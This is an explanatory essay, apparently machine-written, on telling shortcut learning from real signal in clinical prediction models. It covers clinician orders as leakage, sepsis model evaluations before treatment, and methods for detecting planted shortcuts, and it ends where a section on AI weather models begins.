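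A model's performance can also drop because it is applied to unfamiliar cases. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) checks for this by comparing performance before and after the change on the kinds of cases that occur in both periods. If the model does as well as before on those, the relation it learned still holds for them, and the drop comes from a different mix of cases. Results are harder to interpret when a model is moved to another hospital, as Do and colleagues did with sepsis models, because patients, treatment and record-keeping can all change at once.

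## Telling a shortcut from a real signal that appears late

A model that relies on doctors' test orders can have exactly the same horizon profile as one that relies on a genuine late sign of illness. Suppose a hospital predicts deterioration from two scores. One summarises the patient's physiology, and the other reflects whether a clinician has ordered tests. Each score has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are independent, both among patients who go on to deteriorate and among those who don't.

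Let d′ be the distance between the averages of those two groups, in standard deviations. Physiology separates the groups gradually, while the order is uninformative until the last three hours:

$$d'_{\text{phys}}(h) = 1.2\,e^{-h/24} \qquad\quad d'_{\text{order}}(h) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } h \le 3 \\ 0 & \text{if } h > 3 \end{cases}$$

If the scores follow normal distributions, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Model A uses physiology alone. Model B gives physiology a weight of 0.3 and the order a weight of 1, so that

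$$d'_B(h) = \frac{0.3\,d'_{\text{phys}}(h) + d'_{\text{order}}(h)}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2}}$$

| Horizon | Model A | Model B | Best weights for that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 6 hours | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 24 hours | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

B is nearly as good as possible at one hour but much worse than A at six. Beyond three hours the order is pure noise, yet B weights it more than three times as heavily as physiology.

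B's curve alone is not enough to tell whether B relies on a shortcut. If a model used, instead of the order, a fall in blood pressure that the illness itself causes in the last three hours, with a d′ of 2 during those hours and 0 before, every number in the table would stay the same. That model would have learned something true about the illness, although it would be no better than B at giving early warning.

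### Why the curve cannot settle it

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved a more general version of this result. In their example, two yes/no features predict a yes/no outcome, and the data come from two places in equal amounts. Overall, the first feature matches the outcome 75% of the time and the second 85%. There are at least two ways this could come about:

| | First feature matches | Second feature matches |
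|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | 75% in both places | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Possibility 2 | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both places |

The stable feature is the first one under possibility 1 and the second one under possibility 2. But the pooled data are identical in both cases, including how often both features are right or wrong together. So anything an evaluator calculates from the pooled data, including a horizon profile, must also be identical.

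Lin and colleagues also tested this on images of digits in which shape and colour both predicted the label. A method that had to infer which images came from which source scored 67% on new data when shape was the stable feature and 18% when colour was. A method that was given the sources scored 66% and 85% in the same two cases. Source information would have helped the first method in a way that more data of the same kind would not.

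An evaluator therefore has to change something or use outside knowledge. The next table gives B's one-hour AUROC after several changes, with either the order or blood pressure as its second input.

| Change | Order | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Shuffle the second input between patients | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Retrain without the second input | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Score only predictions made before the order | 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.94 |
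| Move to a hospital that orders the tests for everyone on a schedule | 0.59 | 0.94 |

Shuffling shows that B depends heavily on its second input, which the curve alone could not show. But B depends just as heavily on blood pressure, so heavy dependence does not prove that the second input is a shortcut. To tell whether it is one, the evaluator also needs to know what the input is and whether it will be available when the hospital needs the prediction.

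The result also depends on how the evaluator disables the input. If every patient gets the same value for the order instead of a shuffled one, only physiology affects the ranking, and B's curve becomes identical to A's. Its six-hour AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.75. Shuffling measures how much the model depends on the order, whereas a constant value measures how well it can rank patients without it.

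A drop is clear evidence of a shortcut only if the change leaves the correct answer the same. Tanaka and colleagues could be sure of this for search algorithms that use only the order of the values they find. They also tested algorithms that use the values themselves, and there stretching the values can change which algorithm performs best, so a drop might mean only that the model missed a real change in the correct answer. Their results also show that ordinary accuracy can be misleading. Features built from ranks did worst on the original test problems, but for the algorithms that use only order, they held up best on the stretched ones.

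### Why a network might prefer the order

A developer who trains only on the last hour before deterioration should get something like model B, because the order is the better predictor in that hour. But a network could also learn to rely too much on the order when training covers the whole day, because the order is a single entry in the record and easy to extract, while a slow physiological decline may be spread over dozens of measurements.

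Hermann and colleagues studied this competition with two normally distributed features, much like the two scores above. They mixed the features into 100 input values and made one of them easier to extract by multiplying it by a larger number. The core feature alone could predict the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut alone 85%. When the shortcut was 64 times larger, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. This bias toward the shortcut was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models.

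They also derived a rule for an idealised, very wide network with one hidden layer. Let $\mu$ be half the distance between the two classes' averages on a feature, and let $a$ be the number that multiplies it. Under their approximations, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

$$a \times \mu$$

A feature that separates the classes half as well as another will dominate if it is three times as available. Making a network deeper could therefore change its horizon profile even if the data and training horizon stay the same.

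### Slow shortcuts flatten the curve

A hospital's identity is a slower shortcut than an order, which is informative for only a few hours. Suppose model C gives equal weight to physiology and a hospital score, and the hospital score has a d′ of 0.8 at every horizon because some hospitals have more patients who deteriorate than others.

| Horizon | Model A | Model C | Model C within one hospital |
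|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 6 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 24 hours | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Model C performs better than A at every horizon, and its curve is flatter. But its whole advantage comes from comparing patients in different hospitals, and disappears when the evaluator calculates the AUROC within each hospital. Someone looking for a suspicious drop would probably miss this and pick C as the sounder model.

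Such cues are hard to keep out of a model. *When More is Less* (2023) found that neural networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays also encoded which hospital an image came from. Their internal representations distinguished hospitals with near-perfect accuracy, even hospitals that were not in the training data. In *FactoryNet* (2026), a collection of recordings from industrial robots, the calendar day alone predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether one robot's recordings contained a fault.

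Comparing a patient with themselves at different times is an even stricter test, because a fixed trait cannot explain why the patient's risk was higher on Tuesday than on Monday. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of models that read brain activity, similarly notes that a model can memorise people instead of learning the task when each person in the training data has only one label, but that recognising a person is not enough to predict the label when people move between labels. Some outcomes do not allow this comparison. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a dementia diagnosis is a fixed attribute of a person, so no recording schedule can separate it from identity.

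A model can encode the hospital without using it to make predictions. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained 125 models to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays, and varied how much information about age each one retained. They checked whether the models that retained more were also less fair, meaning that their error rates varied more with patients' age. The rank correlation was weak (0.22) in the original data. It rose to 0.67 when they skewed the data so that patients with fluid were about 11 years older on average, and was not significant when they balanced the ages.

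Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of life after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on skewed data. A probe for age would have given nearly the same result in both cases.

### Cutting the record before the order

The most direct test for a fast shortcut is to score only predictions made before the suspect event. In hospitals, that event is usually a sign that clinicians suspect the condition. Yang and colleagues call it a recognition proxy because nobody records the moment of suspicion. An order for a blood culture has a clear timestamp but may be routine screening. A note expressing concern is closer to the doctor's thinking but may be entered late. A diagnosis code can lag by days. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the proxy in advance and repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives.

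The test assumes that clinicians' suspicion leaves no trace in the record before the cut, which is often doubtful. A worried nurse may start taking a patient's blood pressure every 15 minutes, well before anyone orders a culture, and a model can detect the extra measurements. A model that still performs well using only data from before the cut may therefore be relying on a clinician's judgment.

Later information can also remain in a model's inputs after later records are removed. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which concerns predicting students' results from their online activity, warns against summarising the whole course before removing those records. A hospital model would have the same problem if one of its inputs were the patient's highest lactate level, calculated over the entire stay.

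Cutting the record can also make a sound model look bad. If doctors order tests the moment blood pressure falls, cutting the record at the order removes almost all the hours when blood pressure is informative, and the blood-pressure version of B drops to about 0.59. If doctors take two hours to react, the model can keep its advantage during that time. Yang and colleagues add that cutting the record changes which patients remain and how common the outcome is, so the fall in performance does not measure how much the model relied on clinicians.

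Sometimes it is better to move the outcome to an earlier event. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts death as staff disconnect a ventilator, after the family has decided to withdraw care and everyone involved already knows what will happen. The guide suggests counting a referral to palliative care as part of the outcome.

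The problem also exists outside medicine. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) points out that a monitor for language models can score well by raising an alarm after the failure is visible in the text.

### Retraining without the suspect inputs

Retraining a model without the order shows how well it can do without that input. In the constructed example, the retrained model scores 0.79 at one hour, a drop of 0.15. This is much smaller than the drop of 0.35 from shuffling, because a retrained model can give more weight to physiology.

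Deleting test orders works only if nothing else in the record carries the same information. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day at which doctors order a blood test can predict death, in some cases better than the result. A developer who deletes the orders but keeps the timestamps of the results may therefore leave most of that information in the data.

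Other shortcuts can't be removed by deleting a column from the data. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) notes that many methods for correcting shortcuts need the suspect feature to be an explicit input. A doctor's order meets this requirement, but the hospital an X-ray came from does not.

Removing one shortcut can also make another more harmful. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model in which each feature adds a fixed amount to a total if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The model is correct if the total is positive.

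Take a model in which physiology counts for 1.5, the doctor's order for 2 and the hospital for 2. A patient is about to deteriorate in a high-risk hospital, but nobody has ordered a test:

$$1.5 - 2 + 2 = 1.5$$

The model gets this patient right, partly by luck. If the developer makes it ignore the hospital, the total becomes

$$1.5 - 2 = -0.5$$

and it misses the patient. Before the change, the hospital shortcut was compensating for the order shortcut. Alavi proves that removing shortcuts in this model never reduces accuracy on the group where it is worst, but can reduce it on other groups. In simulations, 98% of the predicted losses occurred. A fall in accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the deleted input was legitimate.

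### Moving to a site with other habits

Testing the two versions of B at a new hospital can tell them apart if the doctors there behave differently but the patients' physiology is the same. At a hospital where staff order the tests for everyone on a schedule, the version that uses test orders falls to 0.59, while the version that uses blood pressure stays at 0.94.

Yang and colleagues work through a milder case, in which doctors in both places order tests equally often but with different accuracy. Half of all patients are deteriorating. Doctors in one place judge correctly whether a patient is deteriorating 90% of the time, and doctors in the other 60%. The model learns from equal numbers of their patients and gives every patient with a test order a 75% risk of deterioration.

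| | More accurate clinicians | Less accurate clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an order | 50% | 50% |
| True risk after an order | 90% | 60% |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Mean squared error | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The model does worse on the second group than giving everyone a risk of 50%, which would have an error of 0.25. A hospital that monitored only how often its doctors ordered tests would not notice the problem.

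*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) points out that real hospitals differ in many other ways too, even after they have converted their records to a common format. It therefore helps to test model A at the new hospital as well. If A keeps its 0.79 while B's score drops sharply, the order is the likely cause. If both scores fall, the patients or the measurements may have changed.

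A model that relies on a shortcut can still do well at a new site, because doctors trained in the same way tend to order the same tests. Before trusting a good result there, the evaluator should check that the suspect habit differs between the sites.

### Planting a known shortcut

An evaluator who finds no shortcut needs to know whether their method would have found one. They can check by adding an artificial cue to the training data, confirming that the model has learned it, and seeing whether the method detects it.

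In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a cue to one class of training images, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue only if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. They then tried methods meant to explain a model's decisions, such as highlighting the most influential pixels.

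Some of these methods worked when the researchers already knew which visible cue to look for. They were less effective for the blur, and none reliably exposed a cue that the user did not know about. The pixel-highlighting methods could also suggest a shortcut where there was none. In a study with 200 people, no method helped participants who had not been told about possible cues.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, reports that explanations contain significant information about unknown shortcuts. The two findings are compatible if a statistical comparison can detect differences that people miss when they look at the explanations.

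Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, planted a spike at the first time point of every training example in one class. On one dataset of hand movements, accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 90% to 49%. Their detector measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each time point, averages this over a class, and calculates the share that belongs to the most influential point:

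$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{largest average sensitivity at any time point}}{\text{sum of average sensitivities over all time points}}$$

The detector counts any score above 0.15 as a shortcut. It found 19 of 24 planted spikes and raised no false alarms on the original datasets, but one of those datasets scored 0.146, so a slightly lower threshold would have produced a false alarm. In four datasets, the detector also flagged the unaltered class after the spikes were planted. It looks for a cue at a fixed time point, but a doctor's order can arrive at any hour, which would probably spread the sensitivity over many points.

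Planting a correlation in training data doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained sound classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with another sound. They tested each classifier on target clips with and without the second sound. Without it, recall, averaged over target and other clips, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for liquids recorded with female speech. It did not fall for dogs recorded with clocks, so the dog classifier served as a negative control. Their detection method, which describes the most influential parts of each clip in words, clearly identified three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned.

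They also trained comparison models on clips without the second sound, which lets us check whether the two sets of test clips were equally difficult. For liquids, the comparison model scored 0.83 on both sets, so the shortcut model's drop is convincing evidence of a shortcut. For birds recorded with wind, the shortcut model's recall fell by 0.18 without the wind, but the comparison model's recall also fell by 0.08. Nearly half of the apparent shortcut effect may therefore have come from harder clips.

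An evaluator could test a horizon profile by planting two artificial inputs in separate copies of the training data, one informative only in the last three hours and one equally informative at every horizon. If the profile reveals the first but not the second, it might also miss a shortcut such as a hospital identifier, which can be just as informative at long horizons as at short ones. Gradually weakening each input would show how weak a shortcut the profile can detect, at least for cues that resemble the planted ones.

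## Clinical deterioration models before and after doctors act

A hospital record describes both the patient and what the staff did about the patient. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) calls the second kind of information clinician-initiated data, which includes prescriptions, referrals, diagnoses and any test that isn't routine. One blood test can supply both kinds, because the result measures the patient's body and the order shows that a doctor thought the test was worth doing.

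The timing of a test can reveal a lot about a patient, because a test at an unusual hour, such as 3 a.m., usually means that someone was worried. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite an example in which patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were more likely to be alive three years later than patients whose count was normal but came from a test at such an hour.

Each test also has several timestamps, and confusing them can cause ordinary leakage. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 10:00, a nurse draws the blood at 10:30, and the laboratory reports bacteria the next afternoon. A model running at 11:00 can use the order but not the result, which doesn't exist yet. If the database files the result under 10:30, a careless developer will train the model on information from the next day. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation*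 recommends using the time a result entered the system for a model's inputs, and the time of the blood draw to work out when the illness began.

Treatment complicates the outcome being predicted as well as the model's inputs. Some definitions of sepsis require antibiotics, so the same prescription can be both a predictor of sepsis and part of its definition. If the drug works, the patient may never become ill enough to count as a case, and a correct warning of danger is then scored as a false alarm. Yang and colleagues treat these as separate problems, because removing prescriptions from the inputs does not change how the outcome is defined or how treatment affects it.

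### Predicting from clinicians' actions alone

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could predict outcomes without any measurements of the patient. They used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. These records list the tests, drugs and procedures from the first calendar day, but not test results, vital signs or notes. They also added basic facts such as age, type of insurance and where the patient came from. The table compares their neural network's AUROC with published figures for models that had the full record.

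| Outcome | Billing and admission data | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is rough because the full-record models used data from two hospitals and a different set of patients. They also had 24 hours of data, while a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of billing records.

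The similar scores show that an AUROC of 0.89 for hospital deaths is not evidence that a model has learned physiology. They do not prove that full-record models rely on clinicians' actions, since two models can be about equally accurate for different reasons. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model should beat these figures before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

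In these results, clinicians' actions on the first day helped to predict readmission weeks later, whereas a doctor's order in the constructed two-model case was informative for only three hours. A model that relies on clinicians' actions could therefore have a fairly flat performance curve across prediction horizons.

Such a model can also mislead the doctor whose judgment it relies on. Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, and the result is normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model may still predict a high risk because the test was ordered.

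### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into the record software of many American hospitals, uses a form of logistic regression to score every patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%).

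To approximate when doctors recognized sepsis, Kamran and colleagues used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe an infection is. In 84.8% of the septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They call using such information label leakage, although the orders were available when the model ran.

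The researchers scored the model with three different cut-offs. The last two columns use Michigan's alarm threshold, a score of six.

| Scores included | AUROC | Septic stays flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

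The 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it does not measure forecasting. In the last row, about 5% of flagged stays involved sepsis, which is roughly the rate the hospital would get by flagging stays at random.

Kamran and colleagues also cut the record at each kind of order separately. The AUROC was 0.53 before the first blood culture and 0.61 before the first fluids. They suggest that cultures mattered most because doctors tend to order them when they strongly suspect sepsis.

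But the cuts also removed very different amounts of the record. Fewer than a third of septic patients had an order for fluids, and the median order came four minutes after they met the criteria, so cutting there removed almost nothing. Nearly three quarters had a culture, at a median of 46 minutes before they met the criteria. Comparing the cuts therefore can't show which kind of order the model relied on most.

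### How much of the fall comes from clinicians

Kamran and colleagues built a simple baseline model without orders to separate the effect of orders from the difficulty of predicting earlier. The model used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits.

| Model | Before sepsis criteria | Before first order | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

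The baseline never used clinicians' orders, so the absence of orders cannot explain why its performance fell. Earlier predictions are harder for both models because the illness is less advanced and the record is shorter. Only the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's drop suggests that it relied on signals from clinicians.

Even that estimate is rough, because the two models differ in more than their access to orders. The baseline may also reflect some of the staff's suspicion, since a nurse's assessment is partly a judgment. Some of the baseline's 0.09 fall could then have the same cause as the Epic model's.

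Septic patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first treatment order, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. As a second check, Kamran and colleagues divided these patients into five groups by the number of orders at the earlier time, so that they could compare patients with similar amounts of data. The Epic model did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap was smaller for patients with more orders.

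The scoring method probably lowered the figures too. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay, so peak-score bias raised the scores of longer stays. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, which allows about 15 scores. The median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, which allows about 258. If the scores were random and independent, those counts would give an AUROC of about 0.05. The real bias would be much smaller, but it could easily push a weak model's AUROC below 0.5. Cutting the record at the first order shortens the septic patients' observation time further, which worsens the bias unless the comparison patients lose a similar share of theirs. This bias may be why the confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.47 (0.46 to 0.48) lies entirely below chance.

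If both models were scored the same way, this bias should partly cancel when we compare their drops in performance. The 0.06 is therefore better evidence about the Epic model's strategy than the 0.47.

The alarm flagged only one in five septic patients before clinicians acted, so it gave them little useful warning. The reason matters less to the hospital than this result. Kamran and colleagues attribute the poor performance to both reliance on treatment orders and a lack of early data, which fits the evidence.

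### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, where it was already sending live alerts. They first scored its predictions up to the time each patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if one came earlier.

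| Site | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order | Median lead time before first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 h |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 h |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 h |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 h |

The new model's largest fall is 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the first version in the Michigan study. Dutta and colleagues list medication and procedures among the new model's inputs, so it did not achieve the smaller fall by ignoring treatment. It also outperformed the first version at every site.

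This is encouraging, but it does not show that the new model is independent of clinicians' judgment, partly because moving the cut-off may have removed very little of the record. In Michigan, the median lead time was 7.3 hours before the sepsis criteria and 7.1 hours before the first order. In Oregon, the median dropped from 10.3 hours to 3.4, and AUROC fell the most.

The definition of sepsis is another problem, because a patient counted as septic only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. Untreated sepsis was never counted, so a model could do well partly by predicting whom doctors would treat. The live alerts could also have prompted some of that treatment. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect from the alerts less likely.

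Wong and colleagues also excluded some of the hardest cases. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These exclusions removed 9.8% to 30.1% of septic visits, depending on the site.

The lead times need similar caution. They cover only correctly flagged patients, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases. An alarm that goes off early in a long stay can have a long lead time even if nothing relevant triggered it. Michigan had the longest lead time before the first order but the lowest AUROC.

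Peak scoring may have contributed to the model's higher AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth because visits there were short. The median visit without sepsis lasted only about five hours at these two sites, compared with about 17 hours in Michigan and 24 in Oregon. Wong and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, which is that more patients at Emory and MetroHealth already had sepsis developing when they arrived, making it easier to detect.

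### When the cut removes nothing

Dutta and colleagues applied Kamran's test to the updated model in their silent trial in Massachusetts. Ending each patient's record at the first culture or antibiotic order did not reduce the AUROC for Sepsis-3. But they had already dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the first culture or antibiotic, so the cutoff could hardly have changed the result.

Cutting at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, but a measure that summarises precision across alarm thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This combination suggests that the cut changed which patients were compared. If the remaining patients were sicker on average, a larger share of them would have sepsis, and they would be harder to distinguish from the rest.

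The drop of 0.14 therefore doesn't measure how much the model relied on lactate orders. Still, it undermines the paper's conclusion that performance did not fall significantly before clinical recognition, because that conclusion depends heavily on the choice of recognition proxy.

The hourly comparison by Tuttle and colleagues controlled for time since admission. When they simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as hospitals sometimes do to reduce interruptions, the updated model's average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

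Wong and colleagues cut the record at the first order but did not compare patients at equal times since admission. An evaluator who wants to know what the model adds to clinicians' judgment should do both, because cutting the record doesn't remove the easy comparisons between long and short stays.

### The steepest curve had the smallest fall

Wong and colleagues also scored every prediction on whether sepsis followed within 4 hours, within 12 hours or at any time in the rest of the stay. We can compare how performance changes across these three horizons at each site with the effect of cutting the record.

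| Site | 4 h | 12 h | Rest of stay | Fall along the curve | Fall from cutting at first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Oregon | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Emory | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| MetroHealth | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Emory's version had the steepest curve but lost the least performance when the researchers cut the record, the opposite of what we would expect if a steep curve reliably showed that a model depends on clinicians' orders. Four sites can't settle the question, and differences of 0.01 may be rounding. The last column comes from peak scores, while the curves come from individual predictions. Still, anyone who had used the curves to choose which site to investigate would have picked Emory.

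### Longer warning gaps

Peng and colleagues made predictions from raw bedside signals, such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and varied the gap before the outcome window. These signals contain no orders, so the results show how performance can change with the gap when a model has no direct access to clinicians' decisions.

In intensive care, the AUROC for death hardly changed, from 0.545 with a three-hour gap to 0.537 with a 24-hour gap. Both figures are close to chance, so the AUROC stayed flat mostly because the model could predict little at any gap. The AUROC for kidney injury was highest with a six-hour gap, at 0.697. Accuracy for sepsis fell with a four-hour gap and recovered with longer ones.

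Some of the curves from operating rooms were stranger, rising as the gap grew longer. For one combined change in patients' circulation, the AUROC rose from 0.603 with a 45-minute gap to 0.750 with a 75-minute gap. Peng and colleagues think this reflects changes in surgical stimulation during an operation. These rises do not contradict the monotonicity result, because the patients and the target change with the gap.

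Clinicians still influence the data after orders are removed from the inputs. A drug that raises blood pressure changes the blood-pressure signal, so a model could learn to detect treatment from that signal. This benchmark's definition of sepsis also still depends on clinicians' suspicion of infection.

### Shorter observation windows

Evaluators can also vary how much of the stay a model may use. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) predicted hospital deaths from the internal activations of a small neural network trained on patient records. They did this with the raw activations and again after a sparse autoencoder had converted them into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The table gives the AUROC on two American intensive-care datasets.

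| Dataset | Input | First 48 hours | Whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Direct activations | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| eICU | Sparse features | 0.871 | 0.998 |
| MIMIC-IV | Direct activations | 0.914 | 0.975 |
| MIMIC-IV | Sparse features | 0.836 | 0.997 |

The near-perfect scores come from records that include the end of the stay. By then, staff may have ordered comfort care or withdrawn treatment, so the model may be detecting a death they already expect. The sparse features also do worse than the direct activations in the first 48 hours but better over the whole stay. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that sparse features preserve discrete clinical events particularly well. If so, a record of an event such as a comfort-care order would improve their predictions more than those made from direct activations.

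Longer records also contain more legitimate information, and the prediction is made closer to the death, so end-of-stay orders explain only part of the rise from 0.836 to 0.997. A 48-hour limit also doesn't remove clinicians' judgment, since their first-day actions in Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' data were enough to predict death with an AUROC of 0.89.

### Testing a claim of early recognition

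A model that performs well before the first order can predict the outcome at that stage, but it may not have detected a change in the patient that was already visible. Yang and colleagues propose a test for such detection that requires three times for each patient: when the change first became recognisable, when the model's score crossed the alarm threshold, and when clinicians first acted, as measured by a recognition proxy.

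The first of these is the hardest to establish. Yang and colleagues suggest asking independent reviewers to use criteria fixed in advance to judge whether the patient has departed from the expected clinical course. Validated rules could replace the reviewers for some conditions. Evaluators can't define the change as something clinicians have not yet noticed, because the model would then be ahead of them by definition.

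The reviewers see the record only as it stood at a given moment. For a patient three days after pancreatic surgery, they might see the drain output and laboratory results available by 6:00. They don't see the model's score or what happened later. The set also includes patients without complications, so reviewers can't assume that something went wrong.

Because reviewers assess the record at intervals, they can only say that the change became recognisable between two times. Suppose they see no departure at 6:00 but do see one at 12:00, and the surgical team orders a scan at 20:00. The interpretation of an alarm depends on when it came:

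| Alarm | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 3:00 | A prediction, made before the change was recognisable |
| 9:00 | Unclear, because the change may or may not have been recognisable |
| 15:00 | Recognition five hours before the team's first recorded action |
| 21:00 | No lead over the team |

The full proposal has three tests. Evaluators first check that the reviewers' judgments are clinically valid and reproducible. They then measure how well the model's score distinguishes patients who have departed from the expected course from those who have not, and how many false alarms it raises per day of observation. Finally, they compare the alarm times with the recognition proxy and repeat the analysis with other plausible proxies. The model should run silently throughout, because a visible alarm could prompt the action it is supposed to precede.

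The second test matters because an alarm can do well on timing alone just by going off too readily. An alarm that goes off for every patient on admission would come before almost every recognition proxy but would raise a huge number of false alarms.

Yang and colleagues have not yet tried the method on patient data. Doing so would take a lot of expert time, although they suggest that a second reviewer could reassess only a sample of the records. A more fundamental difficulty is that reviewers depend on the bedside team's record. They would infer from an unplanned scan at 5:00 that someone was worried, and their judgment might then reflect the team's suspicion. Fixed criteria reduce this risk but probably don't eliminate it. The proxy also misses any suspicion that nobody recorded, so even a good result shows only that the model's prediction came before the first documented action.

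### When clinicians' signals are legitimate inputs

A model can be useful even if it doesn't predict deterioration before doctors notice it. A hospital manager planning how many beds and nurses the wards will need tomorrow benefits from an accurate forecast, even if most of the accuracy comes from doctors' decisions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such models for staffing, planning and estimating the prognosis of groups of patients. Billing records may be a good data source for these uses because they are easier to obtain than full medical records and cover far more people.

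Yang and colleagues likewise accept these inputs for sorting patients by risk after an investigation has begun. They argue that hospitals should use a model only at that stage if it has been validated only there. For example, test orders could help decide which of several patients with suspected sepsis needs intensive care first.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also see a use for disagreement between two models. For example, a model trained on clinicians' actions might rate a patient as low risk after a lung scan, while a model that analyzes the scan directly rates the same patient as high risk. Either the image model is wrong about the scan or the doctor has missed something, and both possibilities justify another look.

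These uses still depend on doctors behaving much as they did in the training data. If a high score leads a doctor to order extra tests, those orders enter the record and may raise the next score, even though the patient's condition has not changed.

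## AI weather models: accurate forecasts and missing error growth

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, so AI weather models avoid the main difficulty with hospital records, where doctors influence the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Researchers can also compare these models with physics-based ones, which calculate the weather from the equations of fluid motion. These comparisons show that a model can have an excellent horizon profile and still lack processes that govern the real atmosphere.

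AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather, usually ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF produced ERA5 by running a physics-based model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations. The result is a complete hourly record of the atmosphere, including places where nobody took measurements.

Each training example pairs the state of the atmosphere at one time with its state some hours later, usually six to 24. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) used data from 1980 to 2016 on a grid of about a million points. They trained their model on single six-hour steps for 208,320 updates, then on four-step rollouts for another 5,040, and finally on data from the most recent years.

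The model behind ERA5 has grid cells about 31 km wide, so it can't represent individual clouds. Developers of AI weather models then drop some of ERA5's variables and most of its hours.

### Why the best forecast can be a blur

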